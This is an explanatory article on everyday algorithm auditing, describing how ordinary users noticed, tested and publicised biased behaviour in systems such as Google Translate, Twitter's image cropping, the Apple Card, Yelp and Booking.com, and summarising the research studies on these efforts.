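# Everyday algorithm auditing: how users collectively discover biased AI behaviour

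## What everyday algorithm auditing is

In everyday algorithm auditing, ordinary users of a product notice that its software does something harmful, tell others, test their suspicion together and press the developer for a change. A case from August 2020 shows most of these steps. After an explosion devastated Beirut, a computer engineer named Rezanasab noticed that Google Translate turned the Persian for "condolences" into the English "congratulations" when the sentence addressed the people of Lebanon. Other users tried their own examples, found the same error for some other nations and discussed the results. The complaint soon reached Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif. The Kashmir Observer reported that he reposted a video in which condolences to the Lebanese were translated as congratulations in both Arabic and English, while condolences to Israelis or Americans were translated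 correctly.

An algorithm audit consists of repeatedly giving a system inputs and studying its outputs to judge how it behaves and whom it may harm. The people who retyped that sentence with one nationality after another were conducting such an audit, though nobody had asked them to. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) named the practice and defines it as the ways in which users "detect, understand, and/or interrogate problematic machine behaviors" through their day-to-day dealings with a system. Because of the "and/or", the definition includes even a person who spots one bad output and posts a screenshot without testing the system. In the fuller sense, an everyday audit is one that users start and direct themselves during ordinary use, whereas a formal audit is designed and run by researchers, a company or a regulator.

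### Formal audits and hired crowds

The word "audit" came to this field from research on discrimination. In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed tests for racial discrimination in housing, and social scientists later applied the method to jobs and loans. In a common version, researchers send employers résumés that match in education and experience and differ only in the name, such as "Emily" or "Lakisha". If the replies differ, the name is the likely reason. The Google Translate comparison uses the same logic by changing only the nationality in a sentence, but it lacks the random assignment and large number of trials that allow a researcher to rule out chance.

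Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, proposed carrying this method over to internet platforms. Casual use would often fail to settle the matter, they argued, because platforms personalise what they show. One person's odd result can have any number of causes, and many harms exist only as a pattern across many users. They set out five designs:

- In a code audit, researchers read the program itself, which companies usually keep secret and which may reveal little until someone runs it on real data.
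- In a noninvasive user audit, researchers survey users or collect their normal searches and results, and manipulate nothing.
- In a scraping audit, researchers send a platform repeated queries by script and record what comes back, as a journalist at *The Atlantic* did to count 76,897 film micro-genres on Netflix.
- In a sock puppet audit, researchers write programs that pose as users, so that they can vary one trait at a time.
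- In a crowdsourced audit, people take the place of those programs, usually for pay and sometimes as volunteers.

Sandvig and colleagues thought the crowdsourced design was the most promising, partly because US computer-fraud law at the time made automated access to a website risky, while a paid person using the site by hand was unlikely to break any rule. Researchers have since extended algorithm auditing beyond internet platforms. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), for example, takes it as the precedent for studying AI agents, whose broader tendencies have no clear performance target.

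A crowdsourced audit resembles what the Google Translate users did, since in both many people each try a few inputs, but in a crowdsourced audit a researcher controls the process. The researcher chooses the question, divides it into small tasks, hands these out through a marketplace such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and interprets the answers. The workers usually do not talk to one another. Many do not clearly understand the audit's purpose, and they may not resemble the people who use the product. A worker who sees something strange just outside the assigned task has little reason to follow it up.

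Users who run their own audit can switch to a better question as soon as someone suggests one. They also know things a researcher may not. For example, a Persian speaker needs no instructions to recognize that an output congratulating a city in mourning is wrong. The drawback of this freedom is that nobody is responsible for covering the possible inputs evenly or recording the many times when the output was fine.

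Sandvig and colleagues already knew of one group that worked this way. Customers of Priceline, a travel site where people name the price they will pay for a hotel room, reported their bids on a forum called BiddingForTravel and said whether they had succeeded. Based on these reports, they alleged that the "average bid" Priceline displayed as advice was probably false.

In *User-Based Algorithmic Auditing*, the legal scholar Uri Hacohen (2023) draws a similar boundary between user-driven audits, which users initiate or govern, and user-assisted audits, in which users help an outside auditor. Everyday audits are user-driven. User-engaged audits, in which an organisation sets up the search and recruits users to look for problems, can be either, depending on how much of the work the organisation leaves to users. Hacohen values user-based audits because they do not depend on the platform for their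 data and so can be used to check its own reports. He calls them impartial for this reason, which goes too far, because users can be independent of the company and still have a personal interest in the result. For example, the small business owners who accused the review site Yelp of hiding their good reviews had their own income at stake.

### The range of cases

Shen and colleagues describe everyday audits along three dimensions. The first is algorithmic expertise, or how much users know about the kind of system they are examining. "Everyday" refers to the setting where a problem turns up, so a professional can also conduct an everyday audit. Latanya Sweeney, a professor of government and technology, began her study of Google's advertising after an ordinary search linked her own name with an arrest record.

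Collectiveness is the extent to which users work together, and it can be low even when many people are involved. On the hotel site Booking.com, many guests who gave a hotel the lowest mark in every category found that the site scored it 2.5 out of 10, when they had expected 1 or 0. The site gave them almost no way to talk to each other, so they tested combinations of marks separately and warned later guests in the text of their reviews.

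The remaining dimension, organicness, is the degree to which the process arises among users without outside direction. ImageNet Roulette falls near the middle of this dimension. Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen built this web tool so that anyone could see how a model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, would label a photograph. Their tool prompted the auditing, but users chose the photographs, compared results on social media and sometimes built on each other's findings.

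All these examples come from the 15 cases behind the 2021 paper. The researchers started with a handful of high-profile cases that at least one of them already knew. They drew keywords from these cases ("bias", "harm", "users", "collective" and so on), searched news and social media for combinations of the keywords, and kept the cases that met their definition. They then examined four cases closely, chosen partly for variety and partly because several sources documented each one.

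This is a reasonable way to describe something new, and Shen and colleagues say that the set is not comprehensive. But an audit that nobody noticed had almost no chance of being included, so the set cannot show how often users attempt audits, what share of attempts lead to a change, or how often users' suspicions are right. Inclusion also doesn't mean that a complaint was correct. Yelp's accusers lost in court and never proved the bias they alleged.

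The cases also skew towards people with technical or research backgrounds. In nine of the 15, going by the paper's short descriptions, the person who started the audit was a researcher, programmer, engineer or technology entrepreneur. Shen and colleagues argue that users can uncover harmful behaviour whatever they know about the underlying algorithms. Cases such as Yelp and Booking.com show that this can happen, but not that people without a technical or research background do it as readily or that others listen to them as much. The cases also predate the image generators that became popular from 2022 and the 2024 dispute over how Google's Gemini depicted people.

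### Why testing before release misses problems

Companies test their products, but users still find faults that the tests missed. Shen and colleagues describe a team that spent many months looking for racial and gender bias in its image-captioning system and reducing what it found. Only after release did the team learn of a wide array of other faults. For example, the system labelled mosques, synagogues and other religious sites as "churches". The team had apparently not thought to check for religious bias.

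Interviews with practitioners suggest that this was a common experience. For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) interviewed 35 people on 25 product teams at ten large companies, then surveyed 267 practitioners. Of the survey respondents, 51% rated it very or extremely accurate that their teams often discovered serious issues only after deployment, despite having run user studies. One interviewee said that everyone on his team listed whatever they could imagine might offend, and the team tested for that. A software engineer working on image classification said that a team finds out about unfairness when "someone raises hell online".

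Such a list is limited by what the people who write it know. Another interviewee, who also worked on an image-captioning product, recalled complaints that the system recognised celebrities from some countries but misidentified major ones from others. Nobody on the team knew what all the missing celebrities looked like. This lack of knowledge had let the fault through, and it also made the fault hard to fix by adding more pictures. User studies did not reliably fill the gap. One chatbot team, for example, could bring in only eight or ten participants at a time.

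These figures have limits. Holstein and colleagues found respondents through personal contacts and online communities, and for the interviews they deliberately approached teams whose products had already attracted bad press. The people they reached may have cared about fairness more than most, so their difficulties probably do not come from indifference. Any comparison between testers and users is also lopsided, because problems that testers catch before release never reach the public and nobody outside the company can count them. The evidence shows that internal testing leaves serious gaps, but not that users are better at finding problems overall.

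A more diverse team would still face the other two difficulties, because some harms arise only when people use the system in ways its makers did not foresee. Microsoft designed its chatbot Tay to learn from conversations on Twitter. Users talked to it in ways the developers had not expected, and in less than 24 hours it was producing racist and misogynistic messages. Microsoft then shut it down. The mistranslated condolences are a milder example, since few testers would have had reason to check that sentence about that country before the explosion. Twitter said it had tested its image-cropping software for bias before using it, but in 2020 users still came to suspect that the software favoured white faces.

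Norms also change. A test set covers what its writers thought worth checking when they wrote it. People may later use the product in new ways, or start objecting to outputs they once accepted, and the product will still pass the old test.

Personalisation also makes auditing harder. In a typical audit of a language model, a researcher simulates a use case with a series of prompts and evaluates the answers. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) argues that existing audits can miss harms that arise from how a person interacts with a personalised tool. This objection also applies, at least in part, to users' own audits. If a tool adapts to each person, a second user who enters the same input may get a harmless answer, and the group then cannot tell whether the first report was a fluke.

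### Four stages

Shen and colleagues used their cases to derive a model of how an everyday audit proceeds. It begins with initiation, when a user comes across a suspicious output during normal use. The initiator is the person who first notices and publishes the output, though sometimes many people notice it independently at about the same time. In awareness raising, the initiator shows the output to others, who pass it on. In hypothesising and testing, users propose explanations, often folk theories that may be wrong, and try new inputs to test them. In remediation, someone makes a change that stops or reduces the harm.

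Developers usually carry out remediation, but users can do it too. When TikTok users concluded that the app was suppressing videos by LGBTQ+ people and people of colour, some of them deliberately watched and commented on those videos to help them reach more people. Shen and colleagues also count press coverage and lawsuits as remediation, but treating these as pressure for a remedy is clearer, since neither changes what the system does.

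The paper describes its model as a set of untested assumptions, and the stages don't always happen in order. With Google Translate, awareness raising and testing happened together, because people answered the first report with examples of their own. Some audits skip a stage. When a programmer found in 2015 that Google Photos had labelled his Black friends "gorillas", nobody needed tests to show that the label was unacceptable, and Google moved to change the system. Others stop early. In January 2019 a user pointed out that a Twitter preview had cut off the heads of two women and kept those of two men. A few people replied, mostly to argue over who was to blame, but hardly anyone ran a test, and the complaint went no further until the following year.

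## How users notice biased behaviour

An everyday audit starts only if someone sees an output and recognises it as wrong, which often takes knowledge that other users lack. The Booking.com guests could tell that the score was wrong because they had entered the marks themselves, but someone reading the score to choose a hotel had no way to tell.

Some outputs look wrong in isolation, as the "gorillas" label did, but others look wrong only when compared with other outputs. *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing* (DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues, 2022) describes a case in which users searched Google Images for "unprofessional hairstyles" and got photographs mostly of Black women. No single photograph was an error, but users could see the problem because the page showed many results at once and the results for "professional hairstyles" looked different.

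Often one person makes the discovery. In one case collected by Shen and colleagues, the researcher Safiya Noble searched Google for "black girls" and found that most of the results were related to pornography. In other cases many people notice separately. A group of YouTubers reported that the site was withholding advertising from LGBTQ+ videos, at great cost to their creators. Creators can see what their own videos earn, so each could have suspected this alone. When several people independently report the same thing, it is less likely to be a fluke. They may still be wrong about the cause, because people in the same position can form the same mistaken folk theory.

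### A study of 23 people looking for bias

DeVos and colleagues ran a three-part study with 23 people between November 2020 and February 2021 to find out how people make such discoveries. Each participant first spent about an hour on a video call, thinking aloud while using Google Images. The researchers asked them to find pictures of a librarian, a thug, one person nagging another, a beautiful woman and a wedding. They chose these tasks because they expected skewed results. "Thug", for example, returned mostly pictures of Black men. Participants then made up searches of their own.

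For the next 14 days, participants kept a diary of potentially harmful algorithmic behaviour they came across online. Each report included a screenshot and explained how the participant had found the case, why it might be harmful and to whom. Twenty-two people submitted 160 reports in total. Finally, groups of three to five participants assessed some of these reports together in four workshops.

The researchers derived a three-stage model from what they observed. In search inspiration, something gives a person an idea of where to look. In sensemaking, the person examines the outputs and decides whether they are biased or harmful. In remediation, the person acts against the bias or works out what somebody else should do about it. People move back and forth between these stages. For example, some participants began to doubt whether the results were biased while considering what Google should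 change.

Remediation in this model includes small things users do privately to avoid biased results. When the researchers asked for a picture of a wedding, one participant immediately typed "lesbian wedding" because she was tired of seeing straight weddings. Another searched for "women" instead of "beautiful women" to avoid a page of white swimsuit models. These workarounds help the user, but they may also remove a chance to audit, because someone who already knows how to avoid a biased result doesn't see it and has nothing to report.

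### Chance finds and deliberate searches

In 74 of the 160 reports, participants described something they had come across during ordinary use. The other 86 came from active searching. The chance finds often began with a break in a familiar pattern. One participant noticed that Facebook suggested the reaction "beautiful" only on stories that showed a woman, a feminine figure or a pet. Another typed "nagging" into Google and saw "wife" appear in autocomplete.

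People who searched deliberately usually started from a bias they already knew about in society. One person searched for "maid" because of the film *The Help*, in which the maids are Black women. Another searched for "gamer" after talking with a partner about how few women there are in video gaming. Deliberate searching is efficient, but it leads people towards biases they have already heard about, while a chance encounter can reveal one that nobody thought to look for.

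The near-even split is weak evidence about ordinary life, because these participants had just practised finding bias for an hour and knew that the researchers wanted reports. People without that preparation would probably notice fewer problems by chance.

Deliberate search also carries a risk of confirmation bias. DeVos and colleagues saw some participants predict a bias, find little or no evidence for it and still conclude that they had been right. Others changed their minds. One expected a search for cooks to show mainly women, but decided that the results fitted no stereotype. In *Investigating Youth AI Auditing* (2025), a participant entered "transgender woman" into a generative AI tool and did not get the stereotypes she had imagined. She noticed a different bias, describing the person in the output as "aryan".

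### What participants found and overlooked

Personal experience strongly affected what participants noticed. Seventeen of the 23 mentioned having experienced or been exposed to bias before. Eleven drew on their own identity, eleven on people they knew and twelve on news or other media. A participant who described herself as plus-size noticed how few body types appeared under "group of people".

Participants also found problems that the researchers had not anticipated. The researchers had chosen the wedding task because the results showed mostly Western, Christian ceremonies and lacked same-sex couples. Many participants noticed that disabled people were missing too. One participant's diary entry on "romantic couples" noted that the results covered several cultures but included no middle-aged or elderly couples. The only same-sex couple came from a film preview, and the only picture representing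 interracial couples showed a black hand and a white hand.

Participants disagreed about very similar results. After searching for "beautiful woman", one concluded that every race was represented, while another said she saw nobody with a different skin tone. They searched separately, so their results may have differed somewhat, but DeVos and colleagues saw the same inconsistency elsewhere. Participants sometimes judged one or two pictures of a minority group to be adequate representation and sometimes took them as a sign that the proportions were unfair.

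Participants disagreed partly about what the search results should show. Thirteen participants compared the results with their idea of reality. One thought a page of white male professors would be fair if most professors are white men. Another objected to this reasoning in the case of crime, because arrest figures can reflect institutional bias. Seven participants, conversely, treated the results as evidence about the world. One saw mostly women on a page and guessed that women dominate that field. People who reason this way have no independent standard for judging whether the results are skewed.

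Users' beliefs about the system could also make them less suspicious of bias. One participant thought Google might not have more diverse pictures. Another assumed she would find better ones if she searched for longer.

The study shows that people can document many suspicions, but it does not show how many were right. The researchers sorted the 160 reports by content and did not independently check how many described a real pattern. They had also encouraged participants to send in cases they were unsure about. Only 84 reports included some indication that an algorithm was involved, 126 included an explanation of why the behaviour seemed harmful, and 77 included both.

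Participants earned $5 per report up to a limit of $30, which gave them a reason to find something. Payment cannot explain every report, because participants were paid for at most six each, so at least 28 of the 160 reports earned nothing. The sample also limits the findings. The researchers selected it from 65 volunteers, giving priority to people from marginalised groups. Nobody who volunteered identified as "very conservative", and twice as many women as men took part, although the researchers invited every man who applied.

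### What changed when people interpreted cases together

The workshops gave participants reports written by other people, with the names removed. Each group picked one and wrote a joint report on it. The chosen cases included a search for "person with disability" that returned mainly canes and wheelchairs, and a search for "pretty ear piercings" that returned only white women.

In discussion, participants added experience that the original report lacked. In the disability case, one participant described how the family had searched online for symptoms when a child was diagnosed with autism. This example showed the group how the narrow results could mislead someone. Another group discussed conditions such as depression, which the pictures also left out.

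Participants also raised other explanations during discussion. In the earrings case, one participant suspected that the screenshot showed an advertisement from a company that sold that style, which would mean that Google's ranking was not the cause. A group examining YouTube's recommendations of videos by male game developers said it would need to know the viewer's age, gender, search history and advertising settings, and whether the browser was in private mode. Nobody could answer because the person who had submitted the report was absent. The group raised these questions only when filling in the final report form, after discussing the case at length.

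Discussion made participants more careful about causes, mainly by showing them which evidence was missing. It could also build agreement without adding evidence. The earrings group, which included two women and one non-binary person, began to write "we as women" when describing the pressure to wear jewellery. Solidarity can keep a group working on a complaint, but it does not help establish what the algorithm did. The researchers also included a few reports that did not involve algorithms or did not involve harm, to see whether groups would distinguish them from the rest, but the paper gives no figures on how well they did.

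### How well people detect a pattern

Experiments on detection have had less favourable results. In *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025), Cheng Chen, Eunchae Jang and S. Shyam Sundar tested 769 people in three online experiments. Participants saw a prototype system for recognising emotions in faces and some of the pictures used to train it. In some versions the happy faces were white and the sad faces Black, so the system could learn to treat race as a sign of emotion. In others, all the faces were of one race. The researchers then asked participants whether the system treated all racial groups equally.

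Most participants noticed no bias in the training pictures, according to Penn State's account of the research, *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*. They generally became suspicious only when they saw the system perform badly, for instance by misreading Black people's emotions but not white people's. The third experiment recruited equal numbers of Black and white participants. Black participants were more likely to identify the bias, often only when the unhappy faces were Black.

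These experiments don't directly test everyday auditing, because users of a product rarely see its training data. The reaction to bad performance supports the idea that users notice failures. But the experiments also suggest that people can look straight at a pattern in a collection of pictures without seeing it, which could also happen with a page of image results. The participants in the diary study had practised looking for bias, which may explain part of the difference.

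Detection also depends on how the outputs are arranged. *GLEaN* (2026) condensed an image model's output into aggregate portraits or tables and showed people one of the two formats. Participants detected gender bias in four of five categories with either format, and those who saw the portraits also reported a male bias in the fifth, "vulnerable". In *MIRAGE*, by Maldaner, Deng and colleagues (2025), five people compared images from several models side by side and noticed details they had missed when reviewing one model. Five people are too few to measure an effect, but the result fits the earlier evidence that comparison makes bias visible.

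Auditing an AI system may make people more alert to bias later. *WeAudit* (2025) followed up participants four months after they had audited image generators. Of the 17 who replied, 15 said the session had changed their awareness of how generative AI might cause harm, and about half had since looked for bias in daily life. One participant who had thought mostly about gender now also watched for bias against people from outside the United States. These are self-reports from people who chose to reply, so they show at most that participants pay more attention to bias, not that they identify it more accurately.

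### Who rates a bias as harmful

Before starting an audit, a user must notice a pattern and think it matters. Kingsley, Zhi and colleagues (2024) measured this second judgement in *Investigating What Factors Influence Users’ Rating of Harmful Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination*. They recruited US adults through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and analysed 2,179 responses (the abstract has 2,197, apparently a slip). Each participant saw screenshots of four sets of image-search results in random order and rated how harmful each set was on a seven-point scale. Earlier writers had identified three of the sets as biased, and the fourth showed flowers or trees.

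The table gives the percentage of each group that rated the biased results somewhat, very or totally harmful. The first figure in each pair is for the marginalised group and the second for everyone else.

| Search results shown | Gender | Sexual orientation | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Professor style" or "doctor": only men | 69.1 / 45.2 | 67.1 / 56.5 | 54.9 / 61.6 |
| "Weddings" or "romantic couples": only heterosexual couples | 41.6 / 23.5 | 47.2 / 27.7 | 27.6 / 35.2 |
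| "Babies" or "CEO": only white people | 74.5 / 56.0 | 75.9 / 61.6 | 62.9 / 66.2 |

Kingsley and colleagues then used a regression model for ordered ratings, which estimates the effect of each trait while holding the others constant. For people of a marginalised gender, the odds of giving a higher harm rating were 1.89, 1.56 and 1.82 times those of other participants in the three sets, in the order of the table. For people of a marginalised sexual orientation, they were 1.25, 1.84 and 1.54 times as high. The percentages in the table give a better sense of the gap, because odds 1.89 times as high do not make someone 1.89 times as likely to object.

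Race did not follow this pattern. Belonging to a marginalised racial group had no statistically significant effect on ratings of the first set or the third, which was chosen for racial bias. For the heterosexual couples, participants from marginalised racial groups gave somewhat lower ratings than white participants. The researchers suggest that wide publicity about racism may have made people of every race sensitive to it, but they call this speculative. Another possible reason is that the analysis put all non-white participants into one category, so differences between, say, Black and Asian participants could have cancelled out. This might also help explain why the emotion-recognition experiments, which looked at Black participants separately, did find a difference.

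People who faced discrimination more often in daily life also gave higher harm ratings in all three sets. So did people with friends or family of a marginalised gender or sexual orientation, whose odds of giving a more harmful rating were roughly 1.3 to 1.4 times as high. Having friends or family from a marginalised racial group made no clear difference. Familiarity with algorithms made no clear difference either, which fits the view that people can recognise harm without technical knowledge.

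The paper also claims that greater awareness of societal bias raises the ratings, but its figures do not show a steady increase. In all three sets, people who called themselves "not very aware" had higher estimates than those who called themselves "very aware". Either the relationship is more complicated or the labels in the regression table are wrong.

Participants' explanations show how someone can notice a gap and still dismiss it. The researchers coded 324 written answers, 108 each for harmful, unharmful and neutral ratings. In 47 of the answers explaining an unharmful rating, participants treated the question as a technical one and reasoned that the system worked because the results matched the search term. In another 31, they said the results were diverse enough. One person acknowledged that there were more straight couples but saw no harm because the weddings included people of different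 races. The most common reason for a harmful rating, given in 46 answers, was that the results erased people who exist.

The researchers showed participants the results and asked how harmful the bias was, so these ratings measure severity rather than detection. A user has to come across such results first. The regression models also cover only the biased cases, so they cannot show whether the people who gave high ratings were better judges or just more inclined to see harm anywhere.

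### How the makeup of a user base matters

The results suggest that users are more likely to discover a harm when they include people with relevant experience who see the output. A product can have millions of users and keep a fault for years if the people who would recognise it rarely use the product or see only one output at a time. Even a small minority may bring a problem to light, because a single initiator can be enough. The initiator need not belong to the affected group. Participants in the diary study noticed bias against partners and relatives as well as themselves.

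Once someone has spoken up about a problem, the makeup of the user base affects how many others agree. As a rough estimate from the ratings of the wedding and couple searches, about 30% of all users would rate the results harmful if nine-tenths of users were heterosexual, and about 37% would if half were. The difference is modest, and in both cases most users would not object. A complaint about such results would therefore need to reach the minority who care about it, and a poll of all users could make it look unimportant.

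Demographic categories only roughly predict who will notice what, as the findings on race show. They also leave out differences in politics and values. The diary study had no very conservative participants, so it shows little about what such users would have considered biased in the same search results.

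## How an observation becomes a collective investigation

Other users can join an audit only if the first post gives them something to do. On 18 September 2020 Colin Madland, a PhD student, posted a wide screenshot of himself and a Black colleague on Twitter, and the site's preview showed only Madland. He swapped the two halves of the picture and posted it again, and the preview still showed only him. This gave his readers a suspicion, an example and a test they could repeat with any two photographs. Some repeated the test, while others thought of different explanations, which needed different tests. Many more passed the thread on or reacted to it, which brought in people who had never seen Madland's post.

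Most observations probably never lead to a collective investigation, although nobody has counted the ones that go unanswered. A post may reach too few people, or its readers may have no way to check the claim. They may also agree with it and have nothing to add.

### Participation in four audits

In *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*, Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023) analysed 17,984 tweets from four cases to find out how users share the work. Two were the 2020 cropping dispute and ImageNet Roulette. The third was Portrait AI, a phone app that redraws a photograph as an 18th-century European painting and, users complained, turned people of colour white. The fourth was the Apple Card, a credit card. In November 2019 the technology entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson reported that his limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns.

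The researchers searched Twitter for phrases such as "Image Cropping" and added any tweets that the results referred to, which gave them 33,597 tweets. Many had nothing to do with the audits, so four people labelled 1,200 tweets as relevant or irrelevant. The researchers used these labels to train a classifier that removed the irrelevant tweets from the full set. They then coded 1,800 tweets by hand according to the role each played in the audit and trained a second classifier to code the rest. Both classifiers were 88% accurate. The researchers analysed only the text of the tweets, not the pictures in which users ran their cropping tests.

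| | Twitter cropping | ImageNet Roulette | Portrait AI | Apple Card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 11,323 | 2,813 | 1,440 | 2,408 |
| Participants | 10,160 | 2,286 | 1,226 | 1,687 |
| Participants with more than one tweet | 5.9% | 13.7% | 10.3% | 12.7% |
| Tweets on the busiest day | 3,378 | 617 | 102 | 595 |
| Conversations | 883 | 2,233 | 1,335 | 2,071 |

The great majority of participants in every case wrote only one tweet. In every case but Portrait AI, between a fifth and a third of all tweets were posted on a single day. Complaints about Portrait AI trickled in over 20 months. The app had over a million Android installations, but the complaints drew very few news articles and no celebrities. The app's description was updated with an apology to people of colour and a promise to fix the problem "soon", but users were still reporting the problem when Li and colleagues wrote their paper.

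A conversation here means a tweet and its replies. Three of the cases had nearly as many conversations as tweets, so most people were reporting the same problem without talking to each other. The cropping case averaged about 13 tweets per conversation, but a few very large threads pulled up that average, and at least half of the conversations had only one tweet.

Differences in how the tweets were collected may exaggerate this contrast. A different researcher had gathered the cropping tweets earlier, using slightly different scripts. Li and colleagues see no substantial difference, but the cropping tweets they quote include replies that never mention cropping. In the other cases, a keyword search would have missed many replies of that kind.

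### Who contributed most

Li and colleagues ranked users in two ways. "Content producers" wrote the most tweets, while "content broadcasters" received the most likes and retweets. The two top-ten lists hardly overlapped. ImageNet Roulette, Portrait AI and the Apple Card each had only one account on both lists. Two of those three accounts belonged to the initiators, Kate Crawford for ImageNet Roulette and Hansson for the Apple Card.

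The broadcasters had larger audiences than the producers. In each case, seven to ten of the top ten broadcasters had more than 1,000 followers, compared with four to eight of the top ten producers. The researchers counted followers at the time of their analysis, so some accounts may have gained followers because of the audit. Many top contributors had a research or technical background, including seven of the ten leading producers in the cropping case. The most productive account in the Apple Card case was a bot that combined headlines from conservative news outlets, so the number of tweets is a poor measure of a person's contribution.

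The order of events in the Apple Card case does not fit well with Li and colleagues' view that many individual tweets together drew journalists' attention and so led to changes. Hansson posted on 7 November 2019, and New York's financial regulator announced an investigation on 9 November. Twitter activity about the case peaked on 11 November, two days after the announcement. Hansson's large following, and support from figures such as Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, may have mattered more than the number of people who joined in. Much of the later activity was people sharing news about the case.

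The regulator eventually found no unlawful discrimination. Li and colleagues requested the records and learned that the state had lost the investigation files. The records it still held did not indicate applicants' gender, so outsiders could not check the conclusion.

### The roles that posts played

The researchers gave each tweet at most one of five roles. The table shows the percentage of tweets in each.

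| Role of the tweet | Twitter cropping | ImageNet Roulette | Portrait AI | Apple Card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesising: proposes a cause or a test | 5.7 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Evidence collection: gives a result or an experience | 9.7 | 52.4 | 72.5 | 3.7 |
| Amplification: passes on news, findings or instructions | 4.7 | 30.6 | 17.6 | 85.1 |
| Contextualisation: relates the case to wider social or technical issues | 8.1 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 10.6 |
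| Escalation: reacts, usually with emotion or humour | 69.2 | 13.3 | 8.1 | 0.3 |

These roles did not follow one another in time. People were proposing explanations, sharing results and expressing anger throughout each case.

Few tweets offered explanations. The percentages correspond to roughly 640 hypothesising tweets in the cropping case and fewer than 20 in the other three cases combined. The gap suggests that only the cropping case involved much open debate about causes, although a classifier can easily miscount such a rare category. In one exchange, a user proposed darkening Mitch McConnell's face and lightening Barack Obama's, so that testers could separate the effect of skin colour from that of other features, such as a smile or glasses.

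The evidence category is broad. It includes many people who posted their Portrait AI pictures without meaning to audit anything, and an ImageNet Roulette user who was amused when the tool labelled them a "clown". Evidence was difficult to collect in the Apple Card case because a person had to be married and apply for the card, which could affect their credit rating. Users who provided evidence mostly described their own applications, but far more users shared articles.

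Li and colleagues could not explain why emotional reactions dominated only the cropping case. The collection method may again be part of the reason, because keyword searches tend to miss short, angry replies.

The paper defends reactions such as angry one-line tweets against the charge of "slacktivism", or low-effort activism that mainly makes the participant feel good. Such a tweet adds nothing to a test, but it shows the post to more people and can help push a topic onto Twitter's trending list. The paper also suggests that amplification and escalation are especially critical to getting a response. Its data cannot establish this, because the study is descriptive and its four cases were all highly visible, while failed audits may have contained just as much anger.

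### The missing synthesiser

Shen and colleagues had earlier proposed four roles that designers could encourage users to take on. Initiators identify problems. Generalisers examine the reported cases and work out how far a problem extends and what might cause it. Amplifiers spread the findings, and synthesisers summarise them for others to build on.

The proposal lists roles for people, whereas Li and colleagues classified individual tweets, so the two lists do not match exactly. Hypothesising and evidence collection together cover most of what a generaliser would do, and amplification has the same name in both. Initiation has no category in the later study because the researchers treated every relevant tweet as helping to identify harm. Escalation, the largest category in the largest case, has no equivalent in the proposal, which describes an efficient investigation and leaves out people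 who only want to express anger.

None of the five observed roles matches the synthesiser. Contextualisation comes closest in name, but a tweet connecting a case to the ethics of the technology industry does not summarise what users have found. Some users compiled examples from several places into longer threads, and others directed newcomers to them. These threads were useful, but they could include only what their writers had found among hundreds of conversations. Hashtags did not solve this problem either, since they work only if everyone chooses the same one.

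When nobody brings the findings together, people repeat work. A user who wondered whether the cropping software selected McConnell because of his red tie had no easy way to learn that someone had already swapped the ties. People who saw the first claim may also never see the test that contradicted it. Most participants posted only once, so few stayed long enough to carry knowledge from one conversation to another.

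When nobody gathers users' results, the most serious loss is the overall count. A comparison-based claim, such as that the software favours white faces, depends on how often it does so across many fair trials. Thousands of users may together run enough trials to test the claim, but without the combined results they can't tell whether it is true, and the public mostly sees the examples that people found worth sharing.

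### Two complaints about the same cropping software

The January 2019 complaint about a preview that cut off two women's heads drew only a handful of people. When someone raised it again in September 2020, after the dispute about race, more than a thousand users liked the post, but few discussed it or tested other pictures.

Shen and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the difference. The tests in the race case may have been easier to imitate, as users copied and changed them much as people do with a meme, which hardly happened in the gender case. The Black Lives Matter movement may also have made people more alert to racial injustice in 2020. Users might also care less about gender bias than about racial bias, but the researchers note that an apparently unconnected user who tested the software for gender bias in November 2020 got almost four times as much engagement as the earlier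 gender complaints. Audience size does not explain the difference, because the users who started the two cases had comparably large followings.

No one has properly tested these explanations. The two cases differ in subject, date and presentation, so we can't tell which difference mattered, and chance may also have played a part. An initiator can at least influence how easy a complaint is to imitate. Users in 2019 could have compared photographs of men and women, as the November 2020 user did, but the first complaint did not include a test to copy. It also concerned a picture posted by the technology site VentureBeat, so people could blame the publisher instead of Twitter. Madland had posted his own picture and knew that he hadn't cropped it.

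The lack of interest in 2019 is not evidence for or against the complaint. Twitter's own researchers later examined whether the complaint was right by measuring how the software treated women and men.

### Yelp and Booking.com

From about 2011, small business owners suspected that Yelp hid their good reviews if they refused to buy advertising. Many reported that positive reviews disappeared from the main page after a Yelp salesperson called and they declined. They compared experiences on Yelp Talk, the company's own discussion forum, where some users suggested instead that the filter removed reviews whose writers looked fake because they had no profile picture or few friends. Owners studied which reviews had disappeared, and reviewers visited businesses and posted new reviews to see whether they would appear.

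The complaints soon reached the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection. Shen and colleagues write that the case led to almost 700 lawsuits, but the article they cite, MuckRock's *Read nearly 700 FTC complaints regarding Yelp*, counts complaints to the FTC over four years. One owner alleged 42 of a business's 47 reviews had vanished. Another said a rating fell from four stars to two after Yelp removed 11 positive reviews. By April 2014 the FTC had received more than 2,000 complaints, according to Consumerist's *Yelp’s Controversial Business Tactics Contribute To 2,000 Complaints Received by FTC* (2014).

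Some owners sued, and MarTech's *FTC Discloses Small Business Complaints Against Yelp* notes that Yelp successfully defended a number of these lawsuits. Engadget's *Yelp* (2015) reported the company's announcement in January 2015 that the FTC had examined its review software and sales practices for nearly a year and closed the inquiry without taking action. That decision does not disprove the owners' claims, but the owners never produced the evidence needed to prove them. Their reports could not settle the matter because a fair test would also have needed to include owners who declined to advertise and kept their reviews, and those owners had little reason to post about it.

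Booking.com guests claimed that the worst possible marks still produced a score of 2.5, which anyone leaving a review could check. *Major changes to review scoring method on Booking com*, a post on a site for hostel managers, explains why. Guests rated six categories by choosing one of four faces, worth 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10 points, and the site averaged the six ratings, so no score could fall below 2.5.

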